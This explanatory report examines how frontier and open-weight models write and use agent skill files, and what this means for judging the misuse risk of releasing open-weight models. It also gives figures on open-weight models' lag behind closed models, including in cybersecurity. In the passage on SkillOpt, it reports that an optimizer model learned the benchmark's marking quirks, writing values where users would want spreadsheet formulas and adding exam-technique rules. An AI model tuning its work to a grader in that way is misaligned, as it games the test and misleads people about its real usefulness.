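# Skill files written by frontier models and the risk assessment of open-weight models

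## Skill files, open-weight models and marginal risk

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run programs and act on the results. A skill file, or skill, is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference documents, that the agent reads while it works on a task. Both human experts and AI models write skills. In January 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write a skill for programming CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. People can use Claude only as a service, but the skill was for models that anyone can download and run. A first, simple version drawn from existing documentation made some of these models perform better and others perform worse.

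CUDA programming is ordinary engineering, but nothing in the method limits it to such work. Evaluators test what a downloadable model can do, and developers and governments weigh the results when they judge the risk of releasing it. If a closed model can write instructions for a task that the downloadable model can follow, assessing the downloadable model alone may no longer be informative. That depends on how much a skill file adds, and on whether it adds more to the downloadable model than to the closed one, which people could have used anyway.

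### What is in a skill file

Anthropic introduced the format as Agent Skills in October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Willison (2025) found Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the adopters a day later, and OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent Codex by 20 December.

A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which starts with the skill's name and a description of its purpose in a short block of metadata, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold other documents, templates and program code. When a session starts, the agent's software places the name and description of every installed skill in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. If a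 user asks the agent to fill in a PDF form, the model recognises from the description that the skill applies and opens SKILL.md. That file refers to two others, reference.md and forms.md, and the model opens forms.md because the task involves a form. The folder also includes a Python script that extracts all the form fields from a PDF, and the agent can run the script without reading its code.

Anthropic calls this arrangement progressive disclosure. Under it, an unused skill takes up only a line or two of context, so a user can install far more material than the model could read at once. Most skills are also short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 skill folders and found that the median SKILL.md is 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

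The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, manages files, runs scripts and returns their output. Here it also lists the skills and makes them available, so a skill does nothing without a harness that supports it.

Skills overlap with several other ways of helping a model. A prompt is text that a user supplies for one request, whereas a skill stays on disk and serves a whole class of tasks. Retrieval systems search a store of documents and add relevant passages to the context. They mostly supply facts, while a skill supplies a procedure. A tool, such as a web search function, performs one fixed operation, and the model controls when to call it and how to use the result. A skill can call tools, and it also sets the order of the steps and the checks to make along the way. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training and produces one altered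 model. It requires data, computing power and access to the weights or to a developer's training service. A skill leaves the weights unchanged, and a user can move the same folder from a closed model to an open-weight one.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent skills, formally defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C returns 1 if the skill suits the current situation and goal, and 0 otherwise. The policy π maps the agent's observations and actions so far to its next action. T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface through which an agent or another skill can call the skill. In a SKILL.md folder, the description serves as C, the name is part of R, and the instructions and scripts make up π. The required metadata have no field for T, so the skill's author has to put a stopping rule in the instructions or let the model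 judge when to stop.

Jiang and colleagues liken skills to procedural memory in psychology, the knowledge of how to do something rather than knowledge of facts. Procedural knowledge is the relevant kind for risk assessment because a model may have learned most of the facts about a difficult task in training and still fail at it by taking the steps in the wrong order or omitting a check that a practitioner would make without thinking.

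### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numerical parameters, set during training, that determine its output. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), produced by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. The term is narrower than "open source", since most developers of such models keep the training data and pipeline to themselves. Users reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts, tighten safeguards after an incident or withdraw the model.

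A developer loses these controls once it releases the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that the developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies people already have, and by default it does not see what they do with them. Users can also remove the safeguards through further training. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A skill removes part of that barrier because its user does not need to train the model, though they still have to run it or pay a hosting company to do so.

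The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, though the exact figure varies considerably with the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December 2026. It scored 337 and was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to do as well. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

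The research group Epoch AI used a more lenient rule in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model on its own capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better at the 5% level. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must have a strictly higher estimated score, so two of the six months depend on how one treats statistical ties.

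Both methods probably understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Closed developers may have stronger models than they release, as Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge, and open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. One plausible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for public tests.

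Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single trend line is the right way to describe the gap between open and closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, their August analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses benchmarks typical of each to measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. That time has halved from one era to the next. In their account, a closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, and others then work out what it did and copy it. The gap opens and closes in cycles, so a measurement from any one month may be taken when the gap is near its widest or its narrowest.

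The lag also varies by subject. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Later that month the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the strongest American models 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

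UK AISI adds that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no specific effort at elicitation. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, tools, skill files or further training. A lag measured without good skill files could therefore be longer than the lag a well-equipped user would find, or it could be about right if closed models gain just as much from the same files.

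### Marginal and absolute risk

Whether a lag of a few months is reassuring depends on what a release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of an open model as how much it raises the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A very capable model can therefore carry little marginal risk if people could already do the same harm by other means. Absolute risk is the total risk once the model is available, whatever existed before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound into a large total even when each one looks acceptable. If each of ten releases raised the risk by a tenth, the total would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start. Marginal risk is also hard to estimate. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and judged the research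 insufficient for most of them, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Skill files make the estimate harder still, because they can improve the performance of both the new model and the closed models it is compared with.

### Measuring what a skill adds

Researchers usually measure a skill's effect with paired evaluation, in which the same model attempts the same task with and without the skill. Li and colleagues built SkillsBench on this design. Its 87 tasks cover eight domains, including software engineering (16 tasks), natural science (14), cybersecurity (7) and media production (5). A human specialist would need an estimated one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four hours for another 28.

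Each task comes in a container, an isolated software environment that holds the data and starts in the same state every time. In one condition, the agent receives only the written instruction. In the other, the container also has a directory of skills, which the agent must find and open for itself because the instruction never names them. A test script then marks the output as a pass or a fail, with no human or AI judge involved.

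Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, aiming for three trials per task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 results. The closed models and open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Three of the closed models also ran in their own developer's harness, and they gained different amounts from the same skills in the two harnesses. Comparisons of open-weight and closed models based on these data should therefore use results from the same harness.

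For each configuration the pass rate is the share of successful trials on a task, averaged over the 87 tasks. If p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ the pass rate with them, the effect is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points. Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain,

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

which is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the skills close. A model that rises from 40% to 55% and one that rises from 70% to 85% both gain 15 points, but g is 25% for the weaker model and 50% for the stronger. The two measures can thus give different impressions of who benefits more. Across all configurations, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

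Pairing controls for differences in task difficulty, which would otherwise obscure the effect, but other explanations remain. Skills lengthen the model's context, and the benchmark has no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length, so part of the gain may come from having more context of any kind. Reviewers also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This probably makes the average gain larger than it would be on a random sample of work, even though results were worse with skills on 13 of the tasks they kept.

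The design would also fail if a skill contained the answer to its task. Contributors had to take skills from public repositories or their own earlier experience in the field, and automatic checks rejected any skill that included expected outputs, task-specific file names or commands copied from the reference solution. The main comparison uses only curated skills, which human experts chose or wrote and reviewers checked. Li and colleagues also ran a third condition on three configurations, in which the agent writes its own skills and then works with only those. The same model therefore writes and uses the skills, and all three models are closed. No condition had a closed model write skills for an open-weight one, as Claude did for Hugging Face.

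## How a frontier model writes a skill file

The agents in SkillsBench did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues had each agent write its files with skill-creator, an Anthropic skill for producing other skills. Compared with no skills, the pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Curated skills raised the pass rates of the same three configurations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

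Models write much better skills when they can draw on more than their own memory. Some methods give the model scored attempts at similar tasks, and others let it search the web and build its own tests. Skills from the best methods now match or beat human-written ones on SkillsBench tasks, though the comparison is not on fully equal terms.

### Writing from memory

Li and colleagues audited the agents' logs and traced the losses to several problems. Some agents never found the files they had just written. Writing the files also took effort away from the task, and the files that agents did use sometimes contained errors stated with confidence. The lost effort arises only when an agent has to write the file and solve the task in one go, so it would disappear if another model had prepared the file in advance, but wrong instructions would mislead any model that followed them.

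Two other studies tested self-written skills on SkillsBench tasks with different models and found smaller effects. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song et al., 2026) reports a loss of 1.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and a gain of 7.2 points for GPT 5.2. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu et al., 2026) reports a loss of 2.6 points for GPT-6 Luna. A skill written from memory can therefore help or harm, and its user cannot tell which without testing it.

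*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) measured how far model-written skills fall short of human-written ones. The benchmark has 20 tasks, each in several versions, for a total of 100 versions. The model writing a skill sees one version of a task, and the skill then has to work on all of them. Six models from Anthropic and Google wrote skills by four methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out every task, so that only the skills differed. Sonnet passed 10.2% of the time with no skill and 74.5% with human-written skills. The best of the 24 combinations of model and method reached 38.8%, closing about 45% of that gap. Averaged over the six models, the best method reached 31.1%, closing about a third of it. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because Zhong and colleagues kept only versions that an agent had solved at least once with the human skill.

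The model-written files mostly failed by leaving things out. An AI judge listed the key points for each task and found 37% to 41% of them in the average generated file, depending on the method, compared with 93% in the average human-written one. The judge took its key points partly from the human skills, so the measure favours them. Accuracy was about as high on the other versions as on the one the author had seen, so overfitting to that version does not explain the shortfall. For every method, at least 98.9% of the generated skills contained only instructions. A third of the human skills also included scripts, so the executing model doesn't have to work out the same code again.

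Source documents alone do not solve the problem. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six authoring models use five methods to turn a code repository or a set of long documents into skills. A single model, MiniMax-2.5, then used the skills on 187 tasks, trying each task three times. On tasks drawn from repositories, it solved 13.8% with no skill and did worse than that with skills from 16 of the 30 combinations of authoring model and method. On tasks drawn from documents, it solved 23.4% with no skill and between 21.4% and 25.0% with skills, averaged over the authoring models. The margin of error on an overall score is about five points either way, so most differences between the methods could be chance. When the model produced an answer to a repository task but failed, 53% of the failures came from code that would not run or from missing software.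 An authoring model that tested its own instructions would have caught many of these errors.

### Revising against a score

Trying out a skill helps only if the model that wrote it learns something new from the attempt. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise skills for office tasks over four rounds, using two methods. When the model reviewed its own attempts without help, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When a teacher model with access to the human-written skill answered its questions, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round. This result covers one skill-writing model and one category of task. Across the whole benchmark, with fewer rounds, revision with the teacher gave lower accuracy than self-review (27.5% against 31.1%).

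A score on real tasks is a more dependable source of outside information. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to treat skill writing as a kind of training that changes the text instead of the model's weights. In its method, SkillOpt, a target model attempts the tasks and a second model, the optimizer, edits the skill. The tasks are divided into a training set, a selection set for judging edits and a test set used only at the end.

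In each round, the target model first attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default, using the current skill. The harness records its messages, tool calls, outputs and scores. The optimizer separates the failures from the successes and reads them in groups of eight to find recurring errors, because a fix based on a single failure tends to address only that case. It uses the failures to propose missing or corrective rules and the successes to identify behaviour that the skill should preserve. Each proposal adds, deletes or replaces a passage of the file.

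The optimizer then merges the proposals, filters out duplicates and contradictions, ranks what remains by expected benefit and applies only the top few. The default limit starts at four edits per round and falls to two. Yang and colleagues set this limit because an unrestricted rewrite can erase rules that already work. Next, the target model attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill. Its average score on the n selection tasks with a skill s is

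V(s) = (1/n) Σ r(s, xᵢ),

where r(s, xᵢ) is the score on task xᵢ, between 0 and 1. If sₜ is the current skill and s′ the edited one, the next version is

sₜ₊₁ = s′ if V(s′) > V(sₜ), and sₜ₊₁ = sₜ otherwise.

A tie therefore counts as a rejection. This matters because an optimizer can give a plausible diagnosis of a failure and still propose an edit that makes the target model worse.

The optimizer keeps a record of rejected edits and the score drop that followed each one, and consults it for the rest of the current pass through the training data. After each pass (there are four by default), the target model repeats 20 training tasks with the old and new versions of the skill. The optimizer uses the comparison to write longer-term guidance into a protected part of the file, and this change has to pass the same test as any other. It also keeps private notes on which kinds of edit have worked.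 Removing the record of rejected edits lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks. Removing both the longer-term guidance and the private notes lowered the score on spreadsheet tasks from 77.5% to 55.0%, but lowered scores on the other two benchmarks by less than two points each.

With GPT-5.5 in both roles, SkillOpt's finished files for six benchmarks were short, at 379 to 1,995 tokens, and each resulted from only one to four accepted edits. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.8% on these benchmarks with no skill, 66.5% with skills it wrote in one pass, 73.7% with human-written skills, and 82.3% with the SkillOpt files.

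Some of this gain comes from learning how a benchmark marks answers. One rule in the spreadsheet skill is to write calculated values into the cells even where the task mentions formulas, because the marking program reads only values, though many real users would want the formulas. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, a single accepted edit to the skill file raised GPT-5.5's score from 37.6% to 66.9%. A representative rule from that file, to prefer the strongest statement one can justify over weaker ones that are also true, is partly exam technique. When Yang and colleagues applied a skill trained on one mathematics benchmark to another, it added only 1.3 to 3.7 points. Other rules look more generally useful, such as inspecting a workbook's structure before changing anything.

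The gain also depends on how many scored examples the author has. On spreadsheets, SkillOpt reached 47.5% with one training example, 69.0% with a fifth of the training set and 78.0% with all of it.

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same acceptance rule but adds a permanent set of notes on recurring errors, successful strategies and past edits. The system keeps these notes even when it rejects the edit they led to. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 63.7% on four benchmarks with skills developed using the notes, 48.7% with skills developed without them, and 40.4% with no skill. Much of the benefit of repeated attempts therefore seems to depend on the model that writes the skill keeping an organised record of what it has already tried.

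### Web research and self-made tests

SkillOpt needs a supply of tasks that a program can grade. Someone who wants help with a single unfamiliar task often has no such supply. Yan and colleagues designed OpenSkill for this situation. The skill file's author receives the task's instruction and accompanying files, but no solution and no access to the tests that will determine the result.

In the first stage, a model turns the instruction into a research question, and a commercial research agent from Google searches documentation, code repositories, papers and tutorials. A filter strips the benchmark's name from every query so the search does not lead to published answers. Another model uses the agent's report to plan one to four skills. A separate search collects facts that can serve as checks, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the known output of a reference program.

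The author then drafts the skills and carries out the task with them. A second session of the model, which sees the output files but not the author's reasoning or code, writes tests based on the collected facts. When a test fails, a smaller model judges whether the cause is a programming error or a gap in knowledge. If it is a gap in knowledge, the system runs another search. The author can revise the skills up to three times. An agent then attempts the task five times with the final skills under the real tests.

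When Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote and used the skills, OpenSkill raised the SkillsBench pass rate from 25.5% to 43.6%, compared with 44.5% for human-written skills. The next-best automatic method, skill-creator, reached 34.7%. With GPT 5.2, OpenSkill raised the pass rate from 25.0% to 42.1%, compared with 44.8% for human-written skills.

OpenSkill had an advantage in this comparison because it wrote each skill for a task it had been given, whereas SkillsBench's rules kept task-specific details out of the human skills. Near-equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the model writes general procedures as good as the human ones. The distinction matters less to a person with one particular task, who needs only a file made for that task.

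The self-made tests predicted the real outcome poorly. They agreed with it on 60.7% of 84 tasks, while always predicting failure would have been right on 51.2%. Skills that passed the self-made tests passed the real ones 57% of the time. In 12 of the 25 cases where the self-made tests wrongly approved a result, the output nearly passed, meeting about 81% of the real checks on average. Eleven others met about half, and two met none.

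More revision against such tests can make a skill worse. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 82.7% with up to three rounds of revision and 78.0% with up to ten, a drop that Yan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Opus scored 74.5% with skills written from memory alone, 80.6% when the system added web research, 80.8% when it added self-made tests, and 82.7% when it added both. With no skill at all it scored 81.6%, so only the complete system helped, and only by 1.1 points. OpenSkill's large gains came on SkillsBench, whose designers chose tasks where specialist procedures make a difference.

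### Automatic skills that beat human ones

In October 2026, Tao and colleagues reported that automatically written skills outperformed the human-written ones in SkillsBench. Their method, Skill∞, learns from scored attempts and does no separate web research. The author model first reviews earlier versions of the skill, then studies logs of the current version to find out why attempts failed. It writes one or two revisions and states, for each, what improvement it expects and what result would prove it wrong. After a scoring run, a reviewer that has not seen the author model's reasoning rejects any revision that makes no substantive change, that the agent never opened, or that is unusable as written. The author model then decides which version to build on. It can create at most four revisions per skill.

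Unlike SkillOpt, Skill∞ lets the author keep a revision that only ties with its predecessor, since a change can fix one fault before the overall score reflects it. These steps are all written in a skill file, so the author can use them to revise its own instructions. In the main run, the author tightened the rule on ties to require evidence in the logs that the targeted fault had improved. The share of tied revisions it selected fell from 83% to 54%.

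On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 45.5% with no skill, 56.4% with human skills and 60.7% with Skill∞. Skill∞ reached 55.9% with the original instructions, before the author revised them. It therefore needed the self-revision to beat human skills, but achieved most of its gain over no skill without it. Skill∞ also beat human skills with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% to 61.2%), and in a different harness (56.9% to 53.3%).

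The table below lists these results with those of OpenSkill and of the skills that Li and colleagues' agents wrote for themselves. In every row, the same model wrote and used the automatic skills. The three studies used slightly different sets of SkillsBench tasks, so the meaningful comparison is within a row.

| Method | Model | No skill (%) | Automatic skill (%) | Human skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
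| Self-written with skill-creator | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Self-written with skill-creator | GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Self-written with skill-creator | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |
| OpenSkill | Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.5 | 43.6 | 44.5 |
| OpenSkill | GPT 5.2 | 25.0 | 42.1 | 44.8 |
| Skill∞ | GPT-6 Luna | 45.5 | 60.7 | 56.4 |

In Skill∞, the model that writes each skill has more help than the human authors did. It practises on a supplied set of training tasks, and its initial instructions tell it to read the tests for those tasks and, where necessary, the reference solutions. In one of the paper's worked examples, the task is to export the parts of a 3D scene. The model learned how to group the parts correctly from the program that had generated the right answers, and wrote that rule into the skill along with a script. The skill went from failing every test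 attempt to passing all five. This is a legitimate way to build a useful file, but it requires someone to have solved similar tasks already.

The average also covers large differences between fields. Skill∞ scored far higher than the human skills in mathematics (92.0% to 40.0%) and software engineering (65.7% to 47.1%), but lower in natural science (57.1% to 67.1%). In cybersecurity it scored 51.4%, the same as using no skill, while human skills reached 68.6%. Human skills also led in cybersecurity with GPT-5.6 Luna but narrowly lost that lead in the other harness. There were only seven cybersecurity tasks, so the evidence is thin either way. Still, the overall result does not show that automatically written skills have caught up with expert-written ones in the fields that matter most for misuse.

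### How strong the author has to be

In Skill∞, the model that writes the skill file is no stronger than the model that uses it, which suggests that a good procedure can make up for a less capable writer. Yang and colleagues tested this directly by running SkillOpt for two small OpenAI models, once with GPT-5.5 as the optimizer and once with the small model editing its own skill. They kept everything else the same.

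| Benchmark | Target model | Gain with GPT-5.5 as optimizer (points) | Gain with the target model as optimizer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-nano | 19.0 | 11.9 |
| Search questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Search questions | GPT-5.4-nano | 19.0 | 14.1 |

The small models achieved 56% to 74% of the gain on their own. The frontier model was the better author every time, by 1.9 to 7.1 points. So most of the improvement came from the cycle of attempts, edits and tests, and a smaller part came from the frontier model's ability.

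Tang and colleagues found that a stronger source model (the model WikiSkill uses to develop the file) does not always produce a better skill. On the mathematics benchmark, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 56.7% with its own skill, 61.8% with one from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 73.1% with one from Qwen-3.5-4B, a much smaller model. On spreadsheets, by contrast, a skill from Qwen-3.5-4B did not help the larger Qwen-3.6-27B, which scored 40.6% with it and 40.8% with no skill. The larger model scored 76.0% with Gemini's skill and 81.7% with its own. The small model had filled its spreadsheet skill with workarounds for its own limitations, such as keeping Python commands to a single line. A weak model can apparently find a good general rule for choosing between answers, but may be unable to describe a long procedure that it cannot carry out.

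Zhong and colleagues found that the smallest model in both the Claude and Gemini families wrote worse skills than the mid-sized one, but the largest showed no visible improvement over the mid-sized one, which suggests a threshold. Averaged over their four methods, skills by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, gave 26.9% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 31.0% for the largest, Opus 4.6. The averages for the three Gemini models, from smallest to largest, were 22.0%, 31.7% and 31.7%.

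Only Zhou and colleagues compare closed frontier models of their time with open-weight ones as skill writers for the same user. The best overall scores were 20.3% with skills by GPT-5, 19.2% with skills by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.8% with skills by GLM-5, an open-weight model. These differences are within the margin of error. This is a weak test because most of the skills helped little or not at all, and a better method might have revealed a difference between the models.

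On this evidence, using a frontier model to write skill files is useful but seldom essential when a program can score the attempts. Developers or users of open-weight models could get much of the benefit by having the open models write the files. It is unknown whether this holds when the model writing the file has no scores. In OpenSkill, that model has to judge sources and devise tests, which is probably more difficult, and Yan and colleagues ran the full system only with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.2.

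### What authoring costs

An OpenSkill file takes about 749,000 tokens and 39 minutes to produce. Yan and colleagues estimate that their whole run with Opus 4.6 cost about $1,800 at list prices, or roughly $21 per task. The run covered 84 tasks with five evaluation attempts at each, and producing the files used about two-thirds of the tokens.

Methods that learn from scored attempts use more tokens. Skill∞ uses an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens per skill, although 8.2 million of the input tokens are cached text, for which providers usually charge much less. Revising its own instructions took about as many tokens as writing eleven skills, but this is done once and serves every later file. A larger token budget can raise the pass rate, which went from 47.5% with one revision to 82.5% with eight on a subset of tasks where Skill∞ was already known to work well.

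SkillOpt used between 20.8 million and 213.8 million tokens per benchmark, in part because the target model has to repeat the selection tasks after every edit. Each percentage point gained took between 0.6 million tokens, on spreadsheets, and 46.4 million, on questions about scanned documents. However, each SkillOpt file serves a whole benchmark, whereas OpenSkill makes new files for every task.

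These are all one-time costs. Once the file exists, a user pays only for the tokens that the executing model reads and writes, and does not need the optimizer or the frontier model that wrote it again.

The token counts leave out the work of preparing tasks and the programs that score them. For spreadsheets and code, benchmarks already supply both. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only where a program can compute a reliable score. In laboratory work, for example, testing whether a revised procedure is better may mean repeating the experiment, so each round of revision could take days and require materials and trained staff.

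## What happens when an open-weight model uses the file

Any model can use a finished skill file, but one model may gain more than twice as much from it as another. Tang and colleagues gave three Qwen models the same spreadsheet skills, which had been developed with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3.6-27B. Pass rates rose by 18.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 26.2 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 40.9 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The harness put the full text into each model's prompt, so the smaller models' lower gains cannot be due to failing to open the file. The largest model had an advantage, however, because the skills came from its own attempts.

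A weaker model likely gains less because the file leaves out steps the model would not think of, or because the model cannot carry out the steps that are there. Revising the file can fix an omission, so a file that fails on an open-weight model today may work later. Revision is much less likely to make up for an ability the model lacks.

### Steps that a strong model adds unprompted

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the difference comes from steps the skill file omits, such as inspecting a workbook before changing it and checking the result afterwards. A strong model takes these steps anyway, but a weaker model skips them and fails. Someone who tests a skill only on a frontier model would not notice the omissions.

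Lan and colleagues tested published skills on 200 spreadsheet tasks, 70 questions about old US Treasury bulletins and 150 data-analysis questions. The strong models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B, scored higher with the skills in every test. The weaker models scored lower with the skills than without them in six of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The last column of the table gives the results after Lan and colleagues repaired the skills for the weaker model.

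| Weak model | Weights | Task | No skill (%) | Original skill (%) | Repaired skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Open | Spreadsheets | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Open | Data analysis | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Closed | Spreadsheets | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Closed | Treasury bulletins | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Closed | Data analysis | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
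| GPT-5.4-mini | Closed | Spreadsheets | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Closed | Treasury bulletins | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Closed | Data analysis | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |

Only two of the eight rows are for open-weight models. With Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, Qwen3.5-4B solved 31 of the 200 tasks, down from 44 without it. Qwen3.5-2B lost 12 points on data analysis. But both models are very small, and Qwen3.5-122B gained 4.5 points on spreadsheets and 1.3 on data analysis from the same skills. The models that gained were generally stronger than those that mostly lost, and some open-weight models are among the stronger ones.

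### Repairing a file for a weaker model

Lan and colleagues' repair method compares how the two models work on the same training tasks with the same skill. The strong model gets up to five tries at each task. If it never succeeds, the method drops the task because there is no successful run to compare with.

A language model then turns each log into an ordered list of steps. It gives each step one of six general roles (setup, execution, validation, recovery from an error, output or other) and a more specific label, such as "formula repair". The model reads the two logs together so that it uses the same label for the same action in both.

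The next stage measures how far apart the two lists are with an edit distance, the smallest total penalty for matching their steps in order. A step without a counterpart adds 1. A matched pair adds 0 if both labels agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the specific label agrees and 1 if neither does. Dividing the total by the number of steps in both lists gives a score from 0 to 1.

Suppose the strong model opens a workbook, inspects its layout, fills a column with formulas, checks the saved values and delivers the file. The weak model opens the workbook, types in numbers it has calculated elsewhere and delivers the file. The inspection and the check have no counterpart, which costs 2. The formulas and the typed numbers are both execution steps with different specific labels, which costs 0.5. The distance is

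(2 + 0.5) / (5 + 3) ≈ 0.31.

This score does not show where the runs diverge, so a diagnosing model also sorts the differences into five types:

- The weak model omits a step.
- It performs a step to a lower standard, for instance with a looser check.
- It adds a step that fails.
- It takes the steps in a different order.
- It never opens a skill that the strong model used.

The diagnosing model groups similar differences across tasks and proposes a repair for each group. If the weak model omitted a step, the repair makes that step required and adds a test for when it is complete. If the weak model added a step that fails, the repair prohibits it. If the weak model never opened a skill, the repair makes the skill's description clearer. A patching model makes all the edits in one pass, and the weak model tries the tasks again. After at most six rounds, the method keeps the version with the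 highest pass rate on 30 separate validation tasks.

One sequence of patches for GPT-4.1-mini shows why the process takes several rounds. An early patch added an instruction to recalculate the workbook after editing. The model began to do so but often stopped without looking at the result. In one task it only confirmed that the output file existed, and in another it checked row 4 when the answer belonged in row 3. The next patch therefore required it to reopen the saved file and check the target cells, the first and last edited rows, and a cell that should not have changed.

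The repaired skills had the highest pass rate in all eight rows. On spreadsheets, GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate rose from 15.5% with no skill to 48.5% with the repaired one, and GPT-5.4-mini matched GPT-5.4's 86.0% on data analysis. The two open-weight models gained much less. Compared with no skill, Qwen3.5-4B solved eight more tasks out of 200 and Qwen3.5-2B solved four more out of 150, so for them the repair mostly undid the harm from the original files.

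That contrast is hard to interpret because the Qwen models were smaller and their repairs also came from a different model. Qwen3.5-122B did all the diagnosis and patching for the Qwen models, while GPT-5.4 did most of it for the GPT models. No closed model therefore took part in the Qwen repairs. Someone with a published skill, a stronger open-weight model and a few dozen tasks with known answers could carry out the same process.

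The distance scores also complicate the explanation. With Anthropic's skill, GPT-5.4-mini's average distance from the strong model's runs on spreadsheets fell from 0.227 to 0.111, yet its pass rate also fell. The same happened with Qwen3.5-4B, whose distance fell from 0.281 to 0.222. Evidently, a model can do worse by following most of a strong model's procedure than by using a simpler one of its own. Some of the harm may also come from unsuitable rules rather than missing steps. Anthropic's skill requires the agent to always write formulas instead of calculated values, which can lower the score if the model never recalculates the workbook. The repaired version for GPT-5.4-mini makes the choice depend on what the user asked for.

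### Missing procedure and missing ability

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that written instructions can help a model that fails because it skips steps, but will seldom help one that lacks the ability to perform a step. They do not estimate how many failures are of each kind. After the repair, Qwen3.5-4B solved 26.0% of the spreadsheet tasks, while Qwen3.5-122B solved 59.5% with the original skill. The remaining gap could be due to a difference in ability or to steps that six rounds of patching did not capture.

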